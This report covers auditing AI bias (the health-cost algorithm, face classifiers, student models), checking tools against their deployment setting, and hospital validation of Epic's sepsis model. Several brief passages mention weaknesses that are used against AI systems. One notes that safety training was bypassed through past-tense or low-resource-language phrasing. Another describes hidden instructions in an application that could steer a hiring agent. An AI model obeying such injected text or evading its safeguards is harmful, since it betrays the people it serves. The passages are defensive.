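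Testing the algorithm against its label, health costs, would not have revealed this, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

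Two well-known figures from this study are easy to misread. The first is that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the people who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. These percentages are not the share of Black patients who would get help. The increase comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a working model would have to predict.

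The researchers also trained three real models with the same method but a different label for each, leaving race out of all three. The differences were smaller. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
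| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled Black patients' share of the top group. But the group then accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme partly to save money.

The second famous figure is the 84% reduction in bias. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated the work on its own records of 3.7 million commercially insured patients. The measure was how many more active chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same risk scores. The total excess was 48,772 conditions. The researchers and the maker then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that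 combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758:

(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 0.84

The 84% therefore measures how much more fairly the new scores sorted patients in existing records. It doesn't mean that Black patients' illnesses fell by 84%, or that 84% of the people the old algorithm passed over got help.

### Rebalancing and reweighting

The health algorithm could be fixed because the records already contained a better label. When the label is sound but the data includes too few examples of a group, an organisation can add more. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, using software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They combined images from several collections into a dataset called BalancedFace, designed to even out the numbers across age, race and gender, and trained the same type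 of model on it and on two older datasets.

The model trained on FairFace, one of the older datasets, recognised 65.0% of Black women as women, compared with 84.5% of East Asian women, who had the highest rate. With BalancedFace the figures were 72.1% and 81.0%, so the largest racial gap among women shrank from 19.5 points to 8.9, partly because accuracy for East Asian women fell. Overall accuracy also fell slightly. For women in their sixties, the BalancedFace model scored 63.2%, better than the FairFace model but worse than the 68.0% scored by the model trained on UTKFace, the other older dataset.

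These comparisons are rough because Bahiru and colleagues split each dataset into its own training and test photographs, so the three models seem to have been tested on different photographs. Some of the apparent improvement could come from easier photographs of Black women in the new test set. A company that rebalances its data should test the old and new models on the same cases.

Adding people isn't always possible, so developers often use reweighting, which makes some existing records count for more during training. The usual weight for a record from group g with label y is

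w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g) is the group's share of the records, P(y) is the label's share, and P(g, y) is the share of records that have both. Suppose half of the call-centre workers in the hiring data are women, 60% of all workers have a good rating, and women with a good rating make up 24% of the records. If ratings were unrelated to sex, that last share would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so each of these women's records gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.24 = 1.25. Men with a good rating make up 36% of the records, so each of theirs gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.36 = 0.83. After weighting, good ratings are equally common among women and men.

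Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, found that this did almost nothing for models that track what students know. These models predict whether a student will get the next question right, and teaching software can use the predictions to decide what the student practises. The researchers tested four model designs on two datasets, one of 15.9 million answers to maths questions and one of assessment results from the Open University. To measure bias, they drew a curve for each group showing how many right answers the model correctly predicts, and how many wrong answers it mistakes for right, at every possible cutoff. The area between two groups' curves is zero if the model separates right from wrong answers equally well for both.

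In the maths data, all four models predicted less accurately for students from poorer families, whom the researchers identified by eligibility for free school meals or similar support. The area was 0.018 for three models and 0.023 for the fourth. Reweighting left all four figures unchanged to three decimal places. In the Open University data, it changed the gap between men and women by no more than 0.0014. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which trains a model to remove signals that a second model could use to predict a student's group. This usually had no effect either. In the one run where the gap nearly vanished, the model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.71, and the apparent improvement could have been due to chance.

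The face and student results are compatible because BalancedFace added new photographs for its model to learn from, whereas reweighting only changes how much each existing record counts. Dang and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from noisier labels or less data for some students, which neither of their methods can fix. Reweighting breaks the statistical link between group and label. That may help when a model gives one group favourable predictions too rarely, but it doesn't help the model tell a poor student's right answers from their wrong ones.

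Adding new examples does not always reduce bias, however. In the census experiment described earlier, Ceccon and colleagues deleted 80% of the women from the training data and the gap barely changed, so adding those women back would have achieved little. Removing examples can sometimes help. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a carefully selected part of a dataset can reduce bias as well as save energy. The vendor in the hiring example would first need to know whether its tool does badly on a group because there are too few records or because the ratings are skewed.

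### Filtering harmful text

Language models learn from text that includes abuse and threats. Developers can remove some of this material before training, but they more often correct the finished model. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that these later corrections are fragile. It cites studies in which people got round a model's safety training by phrasing a request in the past tense or in a language with little training text, and others in which further training on harmless data weakened the safety training. It also cites recent work suggesting that bias from the first, broad stage of training survives fine-tuning, which is another reason to clean the text before training.

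Filtering also has drawbacks. Word filters catch complaints about slurs as well as the slurs themselves, so they will delete some of what the targets of abuse have written, and the model may learn less about those people. A model that has seen little abuse may also be worse at recognising it, which would matter to a company that wants to screen messages. The face and student experiments didn't test filters, so they don't show how large these drawbacks are or whether filtering narrows gaps between groups. Offensive language and unequal treatment are also different problems. The hiring vendor could delete every insult from the managers' comments and still have a tool that marks women down, because the bias is in the ratings.

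### Why the effect is hard to predict from the data

A developer can't choose what a system produces just by choosing its training data. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official US statistics record them there. They report that giving women the same share of the training images isn't enough, and that no current training method produces the desired result.

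One reason is that models can exaggerate patterns in their data. For example, a captioning tool might have to write "he" or "she" for a masked nurse, in a dataset where 80% of nurses are women. If the picture gives no other clue, the tool will be right 80% of the time by always writing "she", but only 68% of the time by writing "she" for a random 80% of nurses (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Training rewards accuracy, so an 80% majority in the data can become 100% in the captions. Research that Biderman and colleagues cite found that this exaggeration occurs mainly when a person's group is easier for the model to recognise than the thing it is supposed to predict.

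The design of the model also matters. In the student audit, all four designs learned from the same answers, so inspecting the data alone would not have revealed that the most accurate one had the largest gap between richer and poorer students. Unlike the others, it learned a separate difficulty level for each question. When the researchers removed that component, the model's accuracy and its gap both fell to about the level of the others.

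Training also involves chance, because models start from random settings. Material used late in training tends to influence a model more than earlier material, so the same records in a different order can have different effects. In a later stage, people rate a language model's sample answers, and their ratings can reduce the bias it has already learned or add new bias.

Whether a finished model appears biased can depend on a choice that has little to do with its design. Dang and colleagues had to decide which marks in the Open University data counted as success. With a threshold of 70, all four designs showed a statistically significant gap between men and women, although one of the results didn't survive a correction for the large number of tests. At 60, none of the designs showed a significant gap, and at 40, the official pass mark, all of them did. A team that tried only one threshold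 could have concluded that its models were biased or that they were fine, depending on which threshold it chose.

For these reasons, it is best to treat a fix to the data as a guess that needs testing. The team retrains the model, preferably several times from different random starting points, and compares the old and new versions' results for each group on the same cases. It should choose the measure and the threshold before seeing the results.

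### Did anyone get better care?

A fairer score helps patients only if a health system adopts it, the programme then enrols different people, and those people benefit. The health-algorithm study doesn't show that any of this happened, and a search found no later reports that do. The researchers describe putting the improvements into a future version as a goal, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that they were working with the developer.

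According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the algorithm's maker, Optum, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. Another report in the database says New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

In the study, doctors considered whether to enrol those of their patients who scored below the automatic cutoff but above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. Doctors' decisions therefore made up for little of the bias in the scores, which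 suggests that a better score could have changed who got in. The alternatives were simulated, though, and real enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended.

Enrolling sicker patients might not produce the largest benefit. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs gain most from extra care, and the study relies on this assumption without testing it. Researchers could test the effect directly by following patients before and after a hospital switched to the new label, or by comparing hospitals that switched with similar ones that didn't. They would check whether Black patients had fewer emergency admissions or better-controlled blood pressure. The hiring vendor would need similar evidence after replacing the managers' ratings with a better label. It would have to ask its clients whether they hired more of the qualified women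 who applied, since a higher ranking doesn't guarantee a job offer.

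## How can an organisation check that a system suits the setting where it will be used?

A tool with sound data and a sensible label can still be wrong for the company that buys it. The vendor's paperwork can't show whether a call-centre product will work for warehouse supervisors, so the logistics company has to run a context check. The check starts with a review on paper, then tests the tool on old cases, then on live cases where nobody acts on the results, and ends with a limited release. The later steps cost more, and the last one exposes real applicants to mistakes, so it is better to rule out a bad tool early.

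The check should be more thorough when the stakes are higher. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) recommends measures in proportion to the intended use, the potential risks and the field, which may range from entertainment to health care. Organisations also need to adapt any checklist they borrow. Crichton and colleagues describe their long guide as a baseline and tell organisations to work out where it falls short for their sector and use.

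### Describing the decision

The company first writes down the decision that the tool will inform, preferably before anyone sees a demonstration. "We need AI for hiring" is too vague to test. "Recruiters will use a score to choose which 40 of about 200 applicants to interview for each supervisor job" is specific enough. The description also covers whom the decision affects, what a mistake in either direction costs them, whether they can find out about it and challenge it, and how recruiters choose people now. Without that last item, the company can't tell later whether the tool improved anything. (Some laws require a written assessment of this kind, which a later section covers.)

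The tool's output is different from the decision people make with it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, use the example of scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. The court has to decide whether to release the defendant, set bail or detain them, and fairness depends on those outcomes. Some judges follow the scores, some ignore them, and some depart from them in biased ways. A supplier might promise that certain cutoffs will keep racial disparities below a given level, but the disparities can exceed that level if judges apply their own cutoffs. The company should therefore write down what recruiters will actually do with a score, including when they have two hours to review 200 applications.

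### Comparing the decision with the supplier's intended use

Next, the company compares its description with the supplier's. The best place to find the supplier's description is the model card, a short document about a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card lists the model's name and version, its intended uses and users, and the uses its makers advise against. It also describes the test data and the model's performance, ideally with separate results for different groups of people and for combinations of those groups, such as older women.

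In the hiring case, the card would show that the vendor built and tested the tool for call-centre jobs, and it might include a warning against using the tool to reject applicants automatically.

A card has limits, because the supplier writes it and the figures come from the supplier's test cases. Some figures also mean little on their own. For example, if 2% of applications contain a false statement, a tool that never flags anything is 98% accurate. A buyer should ask what share of the test data contained what the tool is meant to detect, what cutoff the supplier used, and how many people from each group the test included.

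A system's test results may not apply to people or cases that the test left out. *The State of AI in Dermatology* describes a device for assessing suspicious skin spots, which flagged 95.5% of the cancers in one trial. Another trial of the device included only spots that family doctors already wanted to biopsy, and nearly all the patients were white. It also excluded crusted and ulcerated spots, although skin cancers often look like that. The article concludes that the device is not a screening tool. A clinic that used it to check every mole on every patient would be using it on people and spots that the second trial didn't cover.

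A method designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another, even when the task, such as ranking people, seems the same. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to understand this the portability trap, and they trace it to how programmers learn to work. Programmers learn to value code that other people can reuse and to sort machine learning problems by their mathematical form. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no predictions, so the same software can handle all three. But once designers have fitted a tool to one setting, including the people who act on its output and the local idea of fairness, it is hard to reuse in another. Selbst and colleagues warn that a system may not transfer well even from one court to the next.

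Retraining on local data helps only partly. Selbst and colleagues consider techniques for adapting a model too narrow, because they treat a new setting as a change in the statistical relationship between features and labels. Suppose the warehouse is the main employer in a small town, while someone turned down by a call centre can apply to five others nearby. A wrongful rejection then does more harm at the warehouse, even if the two sets of records look statistically identical.

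### Testing on local cases

A mismatch on paper shows the company what to look for when it tests the tool on its own past cases (local validation), though it doesn't prove that the tool will fail. The calculation is simplest for a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the vendor also sells a feature that flags applications that list a job the applicant invented.

Such a tool's sensitivity is the share of applications with an invented job that it flags, and its specificity is the share of applications without one that it leaves alone. Suppose the vendor reports 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, measured at call centres where 20% of applications contained an invented job. At the warehouse, only 2% do. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 applications in each place.

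| | Call centre (20% invented) | Warehouse (2% invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an invented job | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of those) | 160 | 16 |
| Honest applications | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of those) | 80 | 98 |
| All alerts | 240 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 14% |

The tool is equally good at telling honest applications from dishonest ones in both places. But the warehouse has so many more honest applicants for each dishonest one that the false alerts swamp the correct ones. A recruiter who had heard that the tool was "right two times out of three" would wrongly suspect six out of every seven people it flagged. In general,

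share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of cases that are positive. A buyer who has the supplier's two figures and a rough idea of p can do this sum before signing a contract.

The sum is correct only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, and they may not. For example, the tool might recognise invented office jobs by their vague descriptions, but real warehouse jobs often have vague descriptions too. The company therefore needs its own cases as well as the supplier's figures.

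The company should also calculate the tool's results separately for each group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 warehouse applicants worked abroad, where the tool can't easily confirm that an employer exists. If the tool's specificity is 90% overall but only 70% for this group, it will wrongly flag 30% of the honest applicants who worked abroad, compared with about 8% of other honest applicants.

Local tests need many applications when the event they measure is rare. Among 1,000 past applications, only about 20 would contain an invented job, so by the margin-of-error formula given earlier, a measured sensitivity of 80% could be off by about 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take nearly 250 invented jobs, or more than 12,000 applications. The company could test fewer applications by gathering the known inventions from several years, measuring sensitivity on those, measuring specificity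 on a separate sample of honest applications, and putting both into the formula with the warehouse's real p. The share of correct alerts in this mixed sample would be misleading, because inventions would be far more common in it than in real life.

Someone also has to check applications that the tool didn't flag. If recruiters ring former employers only after an alert, they will never discover what the tool missed, and its sensitivity will look perfect. Checking a random sample of these applications avoids this problem.

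### Setting the threshold

Many tools produce a score, and the organisation decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alerts. For the warehouse, the choice might look like this if each alert takes 20 minutes to check.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 1,000 applications | Inventions missed | Share of alerts that are right | Hours of checking |
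|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 70% | 313 | 1 | 6% | 104 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 114 | 4 | 14% | 38 |
| High | 50% | 99% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 7 |

The supplier's default is likely to reflect other customers' needs. If the personnel department can spare only ten hours, the low threshold would be a poor choice. It misses the fewest fabrications, but hurried recruiters would probably start rejecting flagged applicants without checking.

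If a score is a true probability, there is a simple rule for setting the threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alert and M the cost of a missed case. Raising an alert is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent, probability × M, exceeds the expected cost of a false alert, (1 − probability) × F. This happens when

probability > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The rule works only if about a tenth of the applications that score 10% contain an invented job, which the company can check on its own cases. The threshold also depends on whose losses F includes. Twenty minutes of a recruiter's time is a small loss, but a false accusation of lying may do the applicant serious harm.

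The company should choose the threshold using one set of cases and measure the results on another. Otherwise the threshold may suit the quirks of the first set and look better than it is. The company should also compare results between the groups at the chosen threshold.

### Running the system silently

A silent trial tests the system on live cases, which are usually messier than old ones. The system runs alongside existing practice, but its results go into a file that the people making decisions can't see. For the ranking tool, recruiters would shortlist applicants as usual for perhaps three months while the tool ranked the same applicants.

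This can reveal problems that a test on old records would miss. Half the warehouse applicants might apply on a phone form that leaves out a field the tool needs, or the scores might arrive after recruiters have chosen whom to interview. The company can also count how many people from each group the tool would have shortlisted and compare those numbers with the recruiters' own shortlists.

The results are kept hidden because some recruiters would go along with the ranking if they saw it first, and their agreement would be weak evidence that it was right. But a silent trial doesn't show what recruiters will do once they can see the scores, which is where court risk scores cause problems. It also doesn't show how rejected applicants would have done in the job, though the company could learn something by interviewing a few, chosen at random from those the tool ranked highly.

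### Releasing it in stages

The next step is to let the system affect real decisions, at first for a few people and under close supervision. A pilot in Utah shows how an organisation can loosen that supervision in stages. In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began using an AI system there to issue first prescriptions for acne. Practising medicine normally requires a licence, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such rules for a limited time to test a new service.

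The pilot is narrow. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it is open only to adults, excludes severe acne and covers only treatments applied to the skin. The system works from photographs of the face and structured clinical information, and it can only choose among treatment plans approved in advance. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's account of the three stages:

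| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The system issues prescriptions, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a handover to a human |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval and must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events.

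Fixing the conditions in advance makes it harder to explain away bad results later. But 100 patients are too few to establish much. If each patient counts once, a system that doctors would agree with only 92% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% in the first stage. Even if none of n patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams but not for drugs that can kill.

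Utah set stricter targets for Legion, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which doctors review before the pharmacy gets them, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards. A system that would agree with doctors 95% of the time in the long run has less than a 1% chance of meeting the first target.

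Automation bias could also raise the agreement figure if doctors see the system's recommendation before making up their own minds. A more demanding test would have them write their own prescription first. The published targets are also overall figures, which could hide a failure in one group. For example, redness is harder to see on dark skin. If ten of the first 100 patients had dark skin, and doctors rejected the system's choice for four of them and for one of the other 90, agreement would be 95% overall but 60% for the patients with dark skin.

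Such results may come late even when a regulator wants them. Utah's first pilot of this kind, which began in January 2026, lets an AI from the company Doctronic handle renewals of common medicines. After about three months, doctors were still authorising every request, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The Utah Department of Commerce said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The state had decided to collect safety data first and examine economic and health outcomes later, including effects on particular groups of patients.

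Some people oppose any loosening of supervision. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot in April. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in several such pilots. Checking only a sample can miss serious errors. If 300 people get a prescription in a month and one prescription in 200 is badly wrong, a doctor who reads a random 30 has only about a 14% chance of seeing a bad one. Nolla's rule that a doctor reviews every side effect helps, as long as patients notice and report them.

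However, having a doctor approve every prescription forever would remove most of the savings, and tired reviewers approve things they shouldn't. Reducing review in stages is reasonable where errors are mild, visible and reversible. A wrong acne cream usually meets those conditions, but a wrongful job rejection doesn't, because the applicant seldom learns of the error and the employer never does.

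The logistics company should therefore loosen its supervision more slowly. In the first stage, recruiters could read every application and see the ranking only after making their own choice. In the second, the tool could set the reading order while another recruiter reviewed all the rejections. In the third, that recruiter could review a random sample of rejections, with extra cases from small groups. Before starting, the company would write down which results would make it stop using the tool, such as qualified women being rejected markedly more often than qualified men. It would also name a person with the authority to stop the tool, and keep the old procedure ready.

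### Repeating the check

A check applies to one version of a system, used on one population for one task. If any of these changes, the company has to repeat at least part of the check. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that he hoped to extend the service to patients as young as 13. Good results in adults wouldn't establish whether it was safe for these younger patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) similarly limits Nolla to the services in its approved proposal, and requires all parties to agree in writing to any change to the proposal.

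Changes inside a company are easier to miss. The logistics company might start advertising on a different website, or a manager might begin using the supervisor ranking to choose forklift drivers because the company already has the software. It helps to rerun the original test cases whenever the supplier updates the model. It also helps to add new cases, because the old ones can't reveal a change in who applies.

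Using the tool can also make it harder to check again later. Once recruiters interview only the applicants it ranks highly, the company stops learning about everyone else. Interviewing a few randomly chosen lower-ranked applicants each month would continue to provide that information.

### When the system is a general-purpose model

The same language model can summarise contracts, draft job adverts and compare applicants, so a company has to check each use separately rather than the model as a whole. It starts by listing what staff want to do with the model. It may find that drafting adverts needs only a quick check, while comparing applicants needs every step described so far.

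For each important use, the company collects perhaps 100 real examples from its own work. Two people who know the job write down what a good answer must contain before they see the model's answers. The company then tests the full system that staff will use, including its standing instructions and any files it searches. It runs each example several times, since the same request can produce different answers. For summaries, the reviewers count invented facts and important omissions separately from clumsy wording, because an applicant can lose a job over an invented gap in employment. The company should also include some questions that the documents don't answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer.

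Thresholds need extra care. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to score applicants out of 100, there is no guarantee that 80 means the same thing from one day to the next, or that people who score 80 do better than people who score 70. The company would have to establish both before using a cutoff.

Staff can also think of new uses in seconds, so the list of approved uses and the person to ask about adding one must both be easy to find. The company should record the exact version it tested, because a supplier may replace the model without changing its name.

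### When the system can act

A software agent is a program that uses a model to carry out steps by itself, such as searching files, sending emails and changing records. Testing the quality of its answers isn't enough, because an agent can do damage while pursuing a perfectly sensible plan. The company also has to decide what the agent can reach and what it may do. A hiring agent's permissions might look like this:

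| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read applications for open jobs | Allowed |
| Offer interview times from a recruiter's calendar | Allowed, up to 30 a day |
| Send an applicant any other message | A recruiter approves it first |
| Reject an applicant | A recruiter decides |
| Open medical or disciplinary records | No access |

Enforcing these limits through the agent's account is safer than relying on written instructions to the model. An application might contain hidden instructions to move the applicant to the top of the list, and a model may follow them. But hidden instructions can't make the agent open disciplinary records if its account doesn't have access to them.

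The Utah pilots use both narrow permissions and compulsory handovers. Legion's system can't write new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled drugs. It must pass a patient to a human clinician at signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or whenever the patient asks. An outside team tried to make Doctronic's system misbehave and found possible weaknesses to deliberate attacks by users. The Utah Department of Commerce concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

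A company should likewise let people attack its agent before release, in a copy of its systems that sends no real emails and contains only fake records. During a silent trial, the agent can list the actions it would have taken without taking them. In the first live stage, it can ask for approval before each action. The company also needs a log of everything the agent does and a quick way to cut off its access.

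### Uses to refuse even if the tests go well

All these steps assume that a good enough result would justify using the system. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) dispute this for systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individual people and use those predictions to make decisions about them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important applications, and found that the same objections applied to all eight. Redesigning the systems wouldn't easily remove these objections, so they argue that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

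One objection is that even an accurate prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose a court can predict perfectly who will miss a hearing. Some of those people would turn up if they had a reminder or a bus ticket, and the prediction alone is no reason to jail them instead. A better test score would not help, because the fault lies in the step from prediction to decision. Another objection is that people may be unable to challenge a decision based on a prediction. A job applicant can correct a wrong date in their employment history, but can't prove that they wouldn't have resigned within two years. The remaining objections include familiar problems that a context check could in principle reveal, such as labels that measure the wrong thing and populations that differ from the training data.

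An employer that rejects a flawed tool protects no one if it returns to a worse process. Without the tool, people make the decision, and they also make mistakes. The call-centre managers in the hiring example were prejudiced before anyone trained a model on their ratings. In the study of the US health algorithm, doctors could have corrected the biased scores but made up for little of the bias.

This reply is strong when the argument is about accuracy, and a silent trial can test it by comparing the tool with recruiters on the same applicants. It is weaker against the other objections. A manager can change their mind after hearing an applicant's explanation, but a score usually stays the same. A widely sold tool can also repeat the same mistake at every employer that uses it, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only the people whose applications they read. Unaided judgement is also not the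 only alternative to the tool. The logistics company could give a short practical test to every applicant who meets the published requirements, or draw lots among them if there are too many to interview.

An organisation therefore has the strongest reason to refuse a system when it would penalise people for something they haven't done and can't prove they won't do, especially if the organisation could offer help instead. If a vendor offered to predict which applicants will resign within two years, the logistics company should decline even if the predictions were fairly accurate. Ranking applicants by skills the job requires is easier to defend, because an applicant can dispute the score by demonstrating the skill.

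## What has testing at the place of use found?

The fullest tests of AI systems in the places that use them come from hospitals, where records usually show whether a prediction came true. Several tests found that a system performed worse than its supplier had reported, and some found that the same product performed very differently between hospitals. It is much less clear whether finding these problems has prevented any harm.

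### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical-record software, offers a model that gives each hospital patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The researchers compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

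Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of all stays) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67% of all sepsis cases). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already recognised many of those cases. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert might have improved care for about one in 38 flagged patients.

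According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alerts. It would, but the model would then miss at least as many cases as it does at the lower threshold, and probably more. Changing the threshold also can't raise the AUC, because the AUC takes every possible threshold into account.

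The gap between the two AUCs probably has as much to do with how sepsis was defined as with the setting at Michigan. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way gets credit for spotting patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients or health systems.

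Later tests showed that the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model also depends on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from one study of nine hospitals, where the model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUC was lowest at a hospital where 12% of stays involved sepsis, and highest at two hospitals where 4% or 5% did. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

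In Houston, the main problem with the Epic sepsis model was the timing of its alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. In the analysis of the six hours before onset, the model gave a warning for only 14.7% of sepsis cases. Among all patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

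Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies and found that Epic's model for predicting whether patients will deteriorate performed almost as well as Epic reported, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.80. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.65, well below Epic's range. For a model that predicts death, they got 0.76 against Epic's 0.89, but that comparison is a little unfair. Two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, who are probably harder to rank because so many of them are seriously ill. In the third, which covered 215,731 older adults, the AUC was 0.82.

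### A better version that still needs local tests

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied widely.

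| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and nobody could have predicted this from Emory's results. The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before they had a blood count, because the model is unreliable that early without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

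Two silent trials show that results depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactic acid test, which is common when sepsis is suspected. Even the better version therefore looks weaker before doctors have acted on a suspicion.

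Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without fine-tuning at three hospitals near Boston. The common method, which judges the model by one high score per hospital stay, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. But nurses and doctors see alerts as they arrive. When the researchers instead checked throughout each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

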